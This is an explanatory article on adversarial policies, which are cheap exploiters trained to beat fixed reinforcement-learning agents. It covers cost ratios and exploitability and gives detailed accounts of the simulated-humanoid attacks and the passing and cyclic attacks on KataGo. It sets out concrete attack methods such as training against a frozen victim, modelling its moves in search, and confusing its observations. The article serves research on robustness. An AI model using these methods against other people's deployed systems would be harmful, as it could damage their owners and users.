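# Cheap specialized exploiters against expensive general-purpose agents

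## Fixed agents, trained exploiters and how their costs are compared

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes actions in an environment, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot, placing stones on a Go board, betting at poker or sending orders to an exchange. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In most modern agents, that rule is a neural network trained over a very large number of practice games. An exploiter is an opponent built only to beat one particular agent. Researchers usually call a trained exploiter an "adversarial policy" or "adversary", and the agent it plays against the "victim".

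Exploiters attracted attention because some cost much less than the agents they beat. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots, some of which won without standing up. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with a fraction of the compute (processor work) used to train it. Their exploiter loses to human amateurs. Whether such results give cheap attackers a lasting advantage depends a good deal on what counts as a cost and how long the victim stays the same.

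### Freezing the victim

A developer who wants a strong player needs a policy that holds up against every opponent it may meet. The usual training method is self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself, so each improvement also changes the opponent. An attacker has a smaller task because it only has to find weak points in an existing policy, provided the victim's owner doesn't change that policy during the attack.

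Gleave and colleagues put this in the language of Markov games, in which play moves from state to state and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the players do. The adversary α and the victim ν each choose an action, $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$. A transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function $R_\alpha$ gives the adversary's payoff. Now fix the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. The two-player game turns into a single-player problem with its own transitions and rewards:

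$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The last expression means that in state $s$ the victim's action is a random draw from its fixed policy. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment. In the simulated penalty shoot-out, for example, an attacker who controls the goalkeeper can treat the kicker the same way as the ball. The attacker's problem is then a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and the attacker looks for the policy with the largest total reward. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly does not know $T_\alpha$, because it also depends on how the victim plays. So the attacker has to learn by playing, and Gleave and colleagues did this with an off-the-shelf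 learning algorithm.

An attacker with full knowledge of the environment and the victim's policy could plan an attack instead of learning one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that such planning yields an optimal attack in polynomial time, which means that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. But Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, too many for this to be practical. In large games, exploiters are therefore found through learning and search, and nobody can guarantee that a better one does not exist.

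In the formulas, the victim's action depends only on the current state. Most of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked used networks with memory, so their actions also depended on earlier observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* handles this by adding as much history to the state as the victim uses, which makes the problem larger but keeps it single-player. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves that a fixed victim becomes part of the environment even when the players see only part of the state, although the attacker must still act on incomplete observations.

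All of this assumes that the victim stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to safety-critical systems, whose developers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. If developers do retrain the victim, $T_\alpha$ changes, and an exploiter trained against the old victim may or may not work against the new one.

### Best response and exploitability

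The optimal policy in the attacker's single-player problem has a name in game theory: the best response to the victim. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the definitions for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Write $v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s average result when it plays $\pi_i$ and the opponent plays $\pi_{-i}$. The best response $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent policy that makes this result as low as possible. The value of the game, $v_i^*$, is what player $i$ gets when both sides play perfectly. The distance between the two is the amount that an ideal exploiter takes from the victim beyond what perfect play would have given it:

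$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

Timbers and colleagues average this quantity over the two players and call the result exploitability. In a symmetric game, the average equals $\delta_i$.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and the loser of a round pays the winner one unit. An exploiter has three pure options:

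| Exploiter always plays | Wins | Draws | Loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |

No mix of moves earns more than the best single move, so the best response is to play paper every time. Perfect play by both sides gives each an average of zero, so this player's exploitability is 0.10 units per round, or about 100 units over a thousand rounds. The best response depends on how the player splits the other 60% of its moves, as well as on the 40% that are rock. If the other 60% were all scissors, the best response would be rock, which would earn 0.60 units per round.

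An attacker can exploit a particular opponent while being bad at the game overall. The exploiter in this example loses every round to anyone who plays scissors. A perfect player, who picks each move with equal probability, can't be beaten on average, but also gains nothing on average against the opponent who favors rock. Timbers and colleagues make the same point with an opponent who always plays rock. Equilibrium play only draws against it on average, even though that opponent is trivial to exploit.

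The attacker also has to find out that the victim favors rock. In 100 rounds, the victim plays rock about 40 times. An even player would average 33, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so 40 could easily be luck. In 400 rounds, the victim plays rock about 160 times, while an even player would average 133 with a standard deviation of about 9, so luck becomes a poor explanation. Those few hundred rounds of watching are the discovery cost, which covers all the resources the attacker uses to find an exploit, including dead ends and tuning. After that, using the exploit only requires playing paper.

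In large games nobody can compute the best response exactly, so Timbers and colleagues train an approximate one. What it wins is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more. They also point out that the exact measure rates a strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play as no less exploitable than a program that always resigns, because both lose in the worst case. The measure doesn't account for how hard it is to learn a winning line, which is where the two programs differ.

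### Gray-box and black-box access

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on what the attacker can see of the victim. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines gray-box access as being able to run the victim's network on any input, but not to read its weights or compute its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. Wang and colleagues note that attackers have this access whenever they can run a copy of the victim, as with an open-source or commercially sold Go program. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the weights.

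Gray-box access is valuable because it lets the attacker query the victim's network on hypothetical positions. A Go exploiter plans by searching through possible continuations, and whenever it is the victim's turn in one of them, the search runs the victim's network on that position to predict its likely move. A black-box attacker has to reach a position in a real game to learn what the victim does there, or else guess from past play.

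Papers use different labels for similar kinds of access to the victim. Gleave and colleagues call their attack black-box because they sampled the victim's actions without limit but did not look at its weights or activations. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) uses "grey-box" for nearly the same arrangement, in which the attacker trains against a fixed victim without inspecting its weights. The unlimited sampling matters more than the label. Gleave and colleagues attacked robots whose weights other researchers had published, so they could run the victims on their own machines for as many practice games as they liked. An attacker who has to play against somebody else's live system may have to pay for every game and may be noticed and shut out.

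### The least compute that beats an agent

Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness to measure how hard a Go policy is to exploit. For a policy π that uses a fixed amount of compute $I$ per move, robustness at level $p$ is the least compute needed to train an opponent that uses no more than $I$ per move and beats π in at least a share $1 - p$ of games. At the 10% level, the opponent has to win at least 90% of its games. Dividing the robustness by the compute used to train π gives a relative, unitless version.

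Without the cap on compute per move, an attacker could download a strong program, give it ten times as long to think, and report a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also exclude training KataGo for longer than the victim, so they report training compute alongside win rates. They also look for a loop in which the exploiter beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the exploiter. An agent that wins because it is better at Go would not produce this loop, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack even if training it took very little compute.

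At a 50% win rate, an agent's measured robustness can't exceed the compute used to train it. An attacker can repeat the victim's training from the beginning, for the same compute, and get an equal opponent that wins half the time without discovering anything about the victim's weaknesses. The ratio of exploiter compute to victim compute can therefore never exceed 1 at this level. With white-box access it falls to zero, because the attacker can copy the weights and train nothing. An exploiter becomes informative when it wins well over half its games or takes much less compute to train than the victim did. The limit of 1 doesn't apply at higher win rates, where an exploiter can take more compute to train than its victim did.

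Researchers can only find upper bounds on this kind of robustness. It is defined as the minimum over all possible training methods, which nobody can search through, so each successful attack shows that the true figure is no higher than the resources that attack used. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a bad method. Lower bounds on exploitability err in the same direction, so the victim may be easier to beat, and with fewer resources, than the best known exploiter suggests, but not harder.

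### Two cost ratios

Published comparisons mostly use a development-cost ratio, the exploiter's cost divided by the full cost of building the victim. A ratio of 0.05 means the exploiter cost a twentieth as much as the victim. This ratio is relevant to whether investing heavily in an agent's general ability also protects it against exploiters.

Developers who learn of an exploit do not build the agent again, though. They repair it, often by training it further on examples of the attack, and the attacker then has to look for something new. The patch-cost ratio covers this stage. It is the cost of finding a new exploit divided by the cost of the repair that the exploit defeats or prompts. If $E$ is the cost of the exploit, $V$ the cost of building the victim and $P$ the cost of the repair, the two ratios are connected:

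$$\frac{E}{P} = \frac{E}{V} \times \frac{V}{P}$$

Building a strong agent usually takes far more compute than correcting one known fault in it, so $V/P$ is large and the development-cost ratio can be small even when the patch-cost ratio is well above 1. This happened when Tseng and colleagues alternated attacks and repairs on a Go program for nine rounds. The last exploiter and all its predecessors together took 26% as much compute as the last victim. But the nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 GPU running for a day) and the nine repairs took 282, a patch-cost ratio of about 18. The repairs took little compute because each only had to stop an attack the defenders already knew, and the last exploiter still won.

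Both ratios depend on how compute is counted. Wang and colleagues estimated that training their main exploiter took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues, who estimated KataGo's training compute differently, put the figure for the same exploiter at 10%. Whether inherited training is counted makes a larger difference. Tseng and colleagues trained a small Go program of a new design for 563 GPU-days and beat it with an exploiter they had adapted from an earlier one. The adaptation took about 73% as much compute as the victim's training, or 467% if the earlier exploiter's training is included.

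Comparisons of training compute mostly leave out failed and discarded runs. Gleave and colleagues trained each robot exploiter for 20 million time steps, against 680 million or more for the victims, but they kept the best of five runs against each victim and chose their settings after a random search with 100 trials. Counting all five runs raises the total to 100 million steps and the exploiter's share of its victim's training from at most 3% to as much as 15%. If every trial in the search had run to full length, the search alone would have taken two billion steps, more than any of the victims received. However, the search can be spread over many victims, and the 680 million also leaves out failed runs by the victims' developers. One of the nine Go attacks used 703 GPU-days because of a poor setting, but Tseng and colleagues entered it at 238, their estimate for a well-configured run. The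 lower figure is fair for someone repeating the attack, but finding it took nearly three times as much compute.

When the unit is compute, neither ratio includes staff time. During another Go attack, Tseng and colleagues noticed that their exploiter was dragging games out to the move limit, and they changed the scoring twice mid-run to stop it. A count of GPU-days leaves out the time people spent watching the games and working out the fix. It does include queries to the victim when the attacker runs a copy, and these can account for most of the total. Wang and colleagues' exploiter used 14% as much compute as KataGo but needed under 2% as many training games, because the victim was searching deeply on every move. When the victim is a live service, the attacker pays for queries through fees or losing trades, which a compute ratio leaves out.

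None of these figures include legal risk, since the researchers attacked programs they were free to download. For someone who manipulates another firm's trading algorithm, that risk may be the largest cost. The ratios also leave out what an exploit earns before a repair ends it, so an attack with a patch-cost ratio of 18 can still be profitable if one success brings in enough.

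## Simulated robots beaten with under 3% of the training steps

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). That earlier team had built two-player games in a physics simulator to show that agents can learn complex physical skills by competing, and they published the trained networks. Researchers still use the games. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, uses them to test a defense against hidden triggers planted in agents.

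Each player has either a humanoid body with 17 motorized joints or a four-legged body, the "ant", with 8. Its network receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven agents in four games:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between humanoids. The victims were three kickers.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The victim was the one published runner.
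- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena and the first to fall loses. There were three victims.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between ants, with four victims.

The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, in each of which an agent reads its sensors and acts once. They practiced against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, because Bansal and colleagues had found that when agents practiced against only the newest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Each exploiter started from a random network and trained for 20 million time steps against one fixed victim. Gleave and colleagues used the same learning algorithm as Bansal and colleagues and rewarded the exploiter only for winning.

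### Results by game

Gleave and colleagues compared each exploiter with the ordinary opponents that Bansal and colleagues had published. These are the win rates against the median victim in each humanoid game:

| Game | Ordinary opponent wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

The exploiting blocker in You Shall Not Pass drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. Blockers that don't move at all or move at random win less than 1% of games, so just lying there is not enough to win. In Kick and Defend, the exploiting goalkeeper also stays on the ground. It wins 93% of games, but goalkeepers that move at random or not at all already win 30% to 50%, because the kicker loses whenever it fails to score.

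A sumo wrestler can't use this trick because it loses as soon as it falls, so the exploiters learned to kneel in the middle of the arena instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling exploiter. Against the other two victims, the exploiters won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. They also did poorly in Sumo Ants. The attack therefore succeeded most clearly in two of the four games, and the largest gain, in You Shall Not Pass, was measured against only one runner.

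A difference in scoring also slightly favors the exploiters. In training, Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner if the blocker was still standing at the end, and nothing if it was not. They also gave goalkeepers a bonus for staying on their feet. Gleave and colleagues counted any stopped runner as a win, so their blocker had an easier job than the ordinary one. The runner had also practiced against opponents with a reason to stay upright, and late in training it probably met few that lay down. Its failures still count, because a runner that doesn't reach the line loses under both sets of rules.

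### Blinding the victim

An exploiter on the ground could win by getting in the way or by what the victim sees. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victims. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left both players' networks unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, the effect depended on the opponent:

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
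|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it do worse against a blocker that physically blocks it. Against the exploiter, the blinded runner wins 99% of games, so the exploiter's body on the ground was not what stopped it. The exploiter had been winning by arranging its joints so that the runner's observations led its network to choose bad actions. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could always ignore it.

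These results form a loop. The exploiter beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the exploiter. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, suggests that this may be why self-play left the victims open to attack. Self-play works best when players can be ranked from weak to strong, because an agent that beats its latest version has then improved. In a game with loops, an agent can keep beating its past versions and still lose to an opponent that none of them resembled.

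The unfamiliarity of the opponents doesn't fully explain the victims' losses. Gleave and colleagues measured how unusual the activity inside the victims' networks was compared with ordinary play. Exploiters caused the most unusual activity. Opponents moving at random came close, but almost never won outside Kick and Defend. Most strange inputs don't make these victims lose, and the exploiter's training consisted of finding the ones that do.

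The masking result is less certain in the other games. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend there, but a clearer one in You Shall Not Pass. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent reimplementation, also found that the masked runner in that game won 99% of games against its exploiter. In the other games, its masked victims mostly played worse against both ordinary opponents and exploiters. The paper attributes this different result to those games giving some positions relative to the victim, so that a fixed value makes the opponent seem to follow the victim. It assumes the original experiment adjusted the value as the victim moved.

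### Humanoids and ants

Gleave and colleagues also asked whether a more complex body makes a victim easier to attack. The exploiter's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers in the victim's input in Sumo Humans, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants. The exploiters won much less often against ants. This fits a pattern in image recognition, where several researchers have argued that classifiers with larger inputs are easier to fool. The exploiters in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* also failed against all four ants.

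But the two bodies differ in stability as well as in number of joints. An ant stands on four legs and is hard to topple. Bansal and colleagues noticed that an ant moving at random is still a good opponent in a small arena, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps. Confusing an ant may therefore not be enough to make it lose, as it is with a humanoid. With only two body types, the experiment can't separate the effect of stability from that of input size. Results also vary between the humanoid games, which all use the same body, so how freely the exploiter can move without losing seems to matter too.

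### One repair and one new exploit

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further against the exploiter. This cut the exploiter's win rate from 86% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the exploiter lost its skill against the ordinary blocker, so they trained another against both opponents, chosen at random. It resisted the exploiter about as well and kept most of its old skill, although the ordinary blocker now won 57% of games, up from just under half.

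Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired runner and found a new exploiter that won 88% of games. It also won 76% against the original runner. The new exploiter wins through physical contact, by lying on the ground where the runner trips over it. They took this as a sign that the repair had removed some of the runner's confusion and forced the attacker into a different method. That reading is reasonable, but one runner and one round of repair are too little evidence to tell whether further rounds would leave any exploits to find.

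Gleave reports that the repair took 20 million time steps, the same as training an exploiter. The patch-cost ratio is therefore about 1 for single runs, or 5 if the attackers again had to train five exploiters to get a good one. Retraining doesn't always stop even the known attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained victims in a different environment against three fixed attackers, and the same attackers still did them serious harm.

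### How far the 3% could move

Twenty million time steps are 2.9% of 680 million and 1.5% of 1,360 million, but both percentages are based on only one of the five runs against each victim and exclude the search for settings.

Gleave and colleagues ran that search on two of the games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, to choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They then used the same settings against all eleven victims, so one search served them all. They do not state how long the search runs lasted. They chose the 20 million figure separately, by hand, after trying lengths up to 40 million and seeing little benefit from more training.

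If every search run also lasted 20 million steps, each victim's share of the search comes to about 182 million. The exploiter's share of its victim's training then depends heavily on what is included:

| What the count includes | Steps per victim | Share of 1,360 million | Share of 680 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20 million | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Five runs | 100 million | 7% | 15% |
| Five runs and a share of the search | 282 million | 21% | 41% |
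| Five runs and the whole search | 2,100 million | 154% | 309% |

If the search runs were a quarter as long, the shared figure would fall to between 11% and 21%. If the search covered 100 settings in each game instead of 100 in total, full-length runs would raise the figure to between 34% and 68%. An attacker with only one target and no published settings to start from could have used more steps than the victim's training took.

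Someone who reuses the published settings can still get a working exploiter with about 3% of the training steps, though perhaps a weaker one than the original. The search for those settings did not include You Shall Not Pass, but they worked there without further tuning, so a later attacker might not need to search at all. An attacker may also need fewer than five runs, since the median of the five beat the ordinary opponents in both Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass. With the published settings, the exploiters in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and at best 81% in Kick and Defend. Against the three sumo humanoids, they won 70%, 12% and 36%.

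The training figures for the victims also leave out failed attempts. Bansal and colleagues got poor results from networks without memory in sumo and the penalty shoot-out, and they compared several ways of choosing practice opponents. Counting the attackers' search but not this work overstates how much training the exploiters needed relative to the victims. It is fairest to compare either one successful run with another, which gives 3% or less, or one whole project with another, for which nobody has published the figures.

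Time steps are probably a fair stand-in for compute here. The victims' networks are small, with no more than two hidden layers of 128 units, and they do no search before acting. Bansal and colleagues trained on each batch of experience three or six times, depending on the type of network, and Gleave and colleagues did so four times. We can't convert time steps to compute exactly because Bansal and colleagues report using four graphics processors but not for how long.

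Training one exploiter took about eight hours on four processor cores. At that speed, the victims' 680 to 1,360 million steps would take 11 to 23 days. So the victims' training was long only compared with the exploiters', and the experiment can't show whether much more training would have protected the victims better. Gleave and colleagues listed stronger systems, particularly in Go, as targets for future work.

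The victims also used much of their training to learn to stand and walk. Bansal and colleagues gave them extra reward for these basics and phased it out over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. At 409,600 samples a round, 500 rounds is about 205 million steps, ten times an exploiter's whole run. A blocker that wins lying down doesn't need to learn these skills. The sumo exploiters had to learn to stay upright, and in 20 million steps they got only as far as kneeling.

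## KataGo beaten with a fraction of its training compute

The simulated robots moved worse than people do, so a lack of skill might explain why they were easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. They mostly attacked its June 2022 network, the strongest at the time. They estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses every human once it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

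In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

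Given a board position, KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses these outputs to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. During self-play training, the network learns to predict the moves the search picks and the results of the games.

Wang and colleagues kept most of this training method but changed the opponent. In "victim-play", the exploiter plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. Gray-box access ruled out starting from KataGo's weights, so they started from a random network. They also expected this to help the exploiter find KataGo's weaknesses rather than just get better at Go. A random network loses almost every game at first, but it can still learn from those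 games because it also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end.

They also changed the tree search. In self-play, one network can supply the moves for both sides, but the exploiter's network would be a poor guide to what KataGo will do. When it is the exploiter's turn in a position $x$, the modified search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

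$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \hat\pi(x)[c] \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the exploiter's win estimates over the positions explored from $c$ onward, $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the probability its network gives to the move, $S$ counts explored positions and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves with high average win estimates so far. The second favors moves that have a high probability under the network but have rarely been explored in the search.

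When it is KataGo's turn, the modified search draws a move at random from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. It therefore models KataGo as it usually plays, mistakes included, whereas ordinary tree search assumes the opponent will look for its best move. This lets the modified search plan around a mistake that a good player would never make. The averages and counts also leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

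These predictions fit a KataGo that doesn't search. To predict a KataGo that does, the exploiter would have to run KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns in the exploiter's search tree, which multiplies the exploiter's compute by the number of visits in KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues did this in some tests, but they trained their exploiters with the predictions that assume no search.

The researchers also needed a curriculum, since an untrained exploiter learns little from losing to the strongest network. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The exploiter played early checkpoints first and moved to a later one once it won more than half its games. For their second attack, Wang and colleagues went through eleven networks this way, then increased the last one's search in stages from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The exploiter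 had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

### The passing attack

The first exploiter trained for 20.4 GPU-days and about 92,000 games, using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, places a few stray stones in KataGo's area and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

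Two human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and that KataGo has won. But the computer rules in these games remove only stones that are certain to die, and they count an empty region as a player's territory only if no enemy stone borders it. A few stray stones can therefore deprive KataGo of most of its territory. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, it predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, but it lost by 86.

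*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer scoring. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had turned off the optional settings that make it play more like a human. So the failure is real, though a little search prevents it. The exploiter won only 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo with 32 or more. The exploiter therefore used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute to beat a program at the level of a weak professional, not a superhuman one.

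Some wins may have required less than 20 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves as near the edge of the board as it can. With no training, it won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. It won every game against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training.

A hard-coded rule stopped the passing attack. It forbids KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves are inside territory that the opponent can't possibly take. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched version is only slightly weaker than the unpatched one, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. However, it plays on long after a game is decided. It also blunders in standoffs where the first player to move loses stones, because it often has to move when it should pass.

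### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new exploiter gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around a few of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human with a few months of experience could save the ring.

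David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, it wouldn't detect when it had returned to its starting point, so it would count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

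The exploiter became effective well before its training ended. The first row below is for an early checkpoint and comes from Tseng and colleagues, who later reused that checkpoint. The win rates are against the patched KataGo.

| Training so far | Share of KataGo's compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 164 GPU-days | 1.0% | First checkpoint to beat KataGo without search |
| 750 GPU-days | 4.7% | Wins 65% at 4,096 visits |
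| 1,206 GPU-days | 7.6% | Wins 94% at 4,096 visits |
| 2,223 GPU-days | 14.0% | Wins 95.7% at 4,096 visits |

A Go expert on the team found that, at about 164 GPU-days, the exploiter let KataGo build a huge group with few liberties and surrounded it with stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo didn't detect that its group was running out of liberties. This strategy, which did not yet rely on rings, worked against KataGo's network without search, but a moderate amount of search was enough to detect the coming capture. To beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, the exploiter had to set traps that closed at least three moves after KataGo's last chance to escape.

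Raising the exploiter's training compute from 7.6% to 14% of KataGo's added less than two percentage points to its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By then Wang and colleagues were training the exploiter against KataGo with much deeper search. Someone who only wanted to beat a superhuman KataGo could have stopped at about half the compute.

### Giving KataGo more time to think

Wang and colleagues tested the finished exploiter against the original, unpatched KataGo as well. The exploiter used 600 visits per move throughout:

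| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% may be chance. The longer trend clearly shows that more search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

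To test whether more search corrects KataGo's mistakes in these traps, the team's Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from games against an older exploiter, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The finished exploiter sets deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with about six in the older games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and reran them with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

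The exploiter might also have won more than 82% of its games against KataGo at a million visits. In five of its nine losses, it reached a winning position but then let KataGo escape, because its search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. When Wang and colleagues had the exploiter simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while the hardest needed 100,000.

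Defending KataGo with search takes a lot of compute because its owner has to run the search on every move of every game. The attacker needs compute for search mainly during training, when its practice opponent has to search too.

### Why 14% of the compute bought under 2% of the games

The cyclic exploiter trained on 1.01 million games and KataGo on 56.6 million, so the exploiter needed 1.8% as many games. Dividing the compute by the number of games gives the average cost of a game:

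| Training run | Games | GPU-seconds per game |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 56.6 million | 24 |
| Passing exploiter | 92,000 | 19 |
| Cyclic exploiter | 1.01 million | 190 |

A game in the cyclic exploiter's training took about eight times as much compute as one in KataGo's, mostly because of the victim's search. During later self-play, KataGo used 1,500 visits for full searches and 250 for quick ones, whereas the victim was using 131,072 visits by the end of the exploiter's curriculum.

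Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's network uses 33.4 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position, while the exploiter's uses 0.7 billion. At 131,072 visits, one KataGo move therefore takes about 4,400 trillion operations if it reuses no earlier results. One exploiter move takes about 20 trillion, even if all 600 of its visits run both networks. At that stage, KataGo uses over 200 times as much computation per move as the exploiter.

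By the 164 GPU-day checkpoint, the exploiter had completed 42% of its training steps with only 7% of its final compute. So most of the 14% went to running a strong opponent that searches for a long time, and much less went to training the exploiter's own network.

### Why a later estimate gives 10%

Training the exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days in both estimates. The ratio of its training compute to KataGo's fell from 14% to 10% because Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days instead of 15,881.

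Nobody has a full record of KataGo's training compute, because volunteers supplied part of it. KataGo's developers documented an earlier run on private hardware, which took 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion rows of training data. The June 2022 network had trained on 2.90 billion rows. Wang and colleagues assumed that the volunteers' rows took as much compute on average as the earlier ones, about 5.5 GPU-days per million, and estimated a total of 15,881 GPU-days. They called this a lower bound because the volunteers ran only large networks and searched more deeply.

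Tseng and colleagues tried to account for the extra cost. They started from a higher rate, about 7.2 GPU-days per million rows, and multiplied it by 1.25 to allow for the deeper search. The 1.67 billion later rows then come to 14,951 GPU-days:

$$6{,}730 + 14{,}951 = 21{,}681$$

With this total, the checkpoint that won 94% at 4,096 visits took 5.6% as much compute to train as KataGo, instead of 7.6%. Tseng and colleagues call the 1.25 a crude estimate, so the 5.6% is also approximate.

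### A small network that loses to beginners

The exploiter's network has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while KataGo's has 40 blocks with 256. A network this small can't hold as much knowledge of Go, but the exploiter doesn't need much. Wang and colleagues put the exploiter on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

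These games slightly understate the exploiter's strength against people, because its search predicted their replies with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the exploiter has trouble even with some other versions of KataGo. One very early checkpoint plays far worse than the final network but resists the cyclic attack better. The Go expert thinks this is because the checkpoint makes many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happen to save the ring.

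The exploiter also gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits when it played KataGo at 4,096 visits. It did best with 128 to 600. The exploiter relies on one mistake that KataGo keeps making, so it only has to search far enough ahead to set that mistake up. A program that won by playing better Go should improve when it searches further.

### What the 14% leaves out

The 2,223 GPU-days cover the run that produced the finished exploiter, but not the passing exploiter, earlier experiments against an older KataGo network, or another exploiter that Wang and colleagues started from an early KataGo checkpoint. This last exploiter learned to beat the patched KataGo through standoffs that the patch had made dangerous. It lost to the original program, so it didn't work as an attack on the KataGo that other people run.

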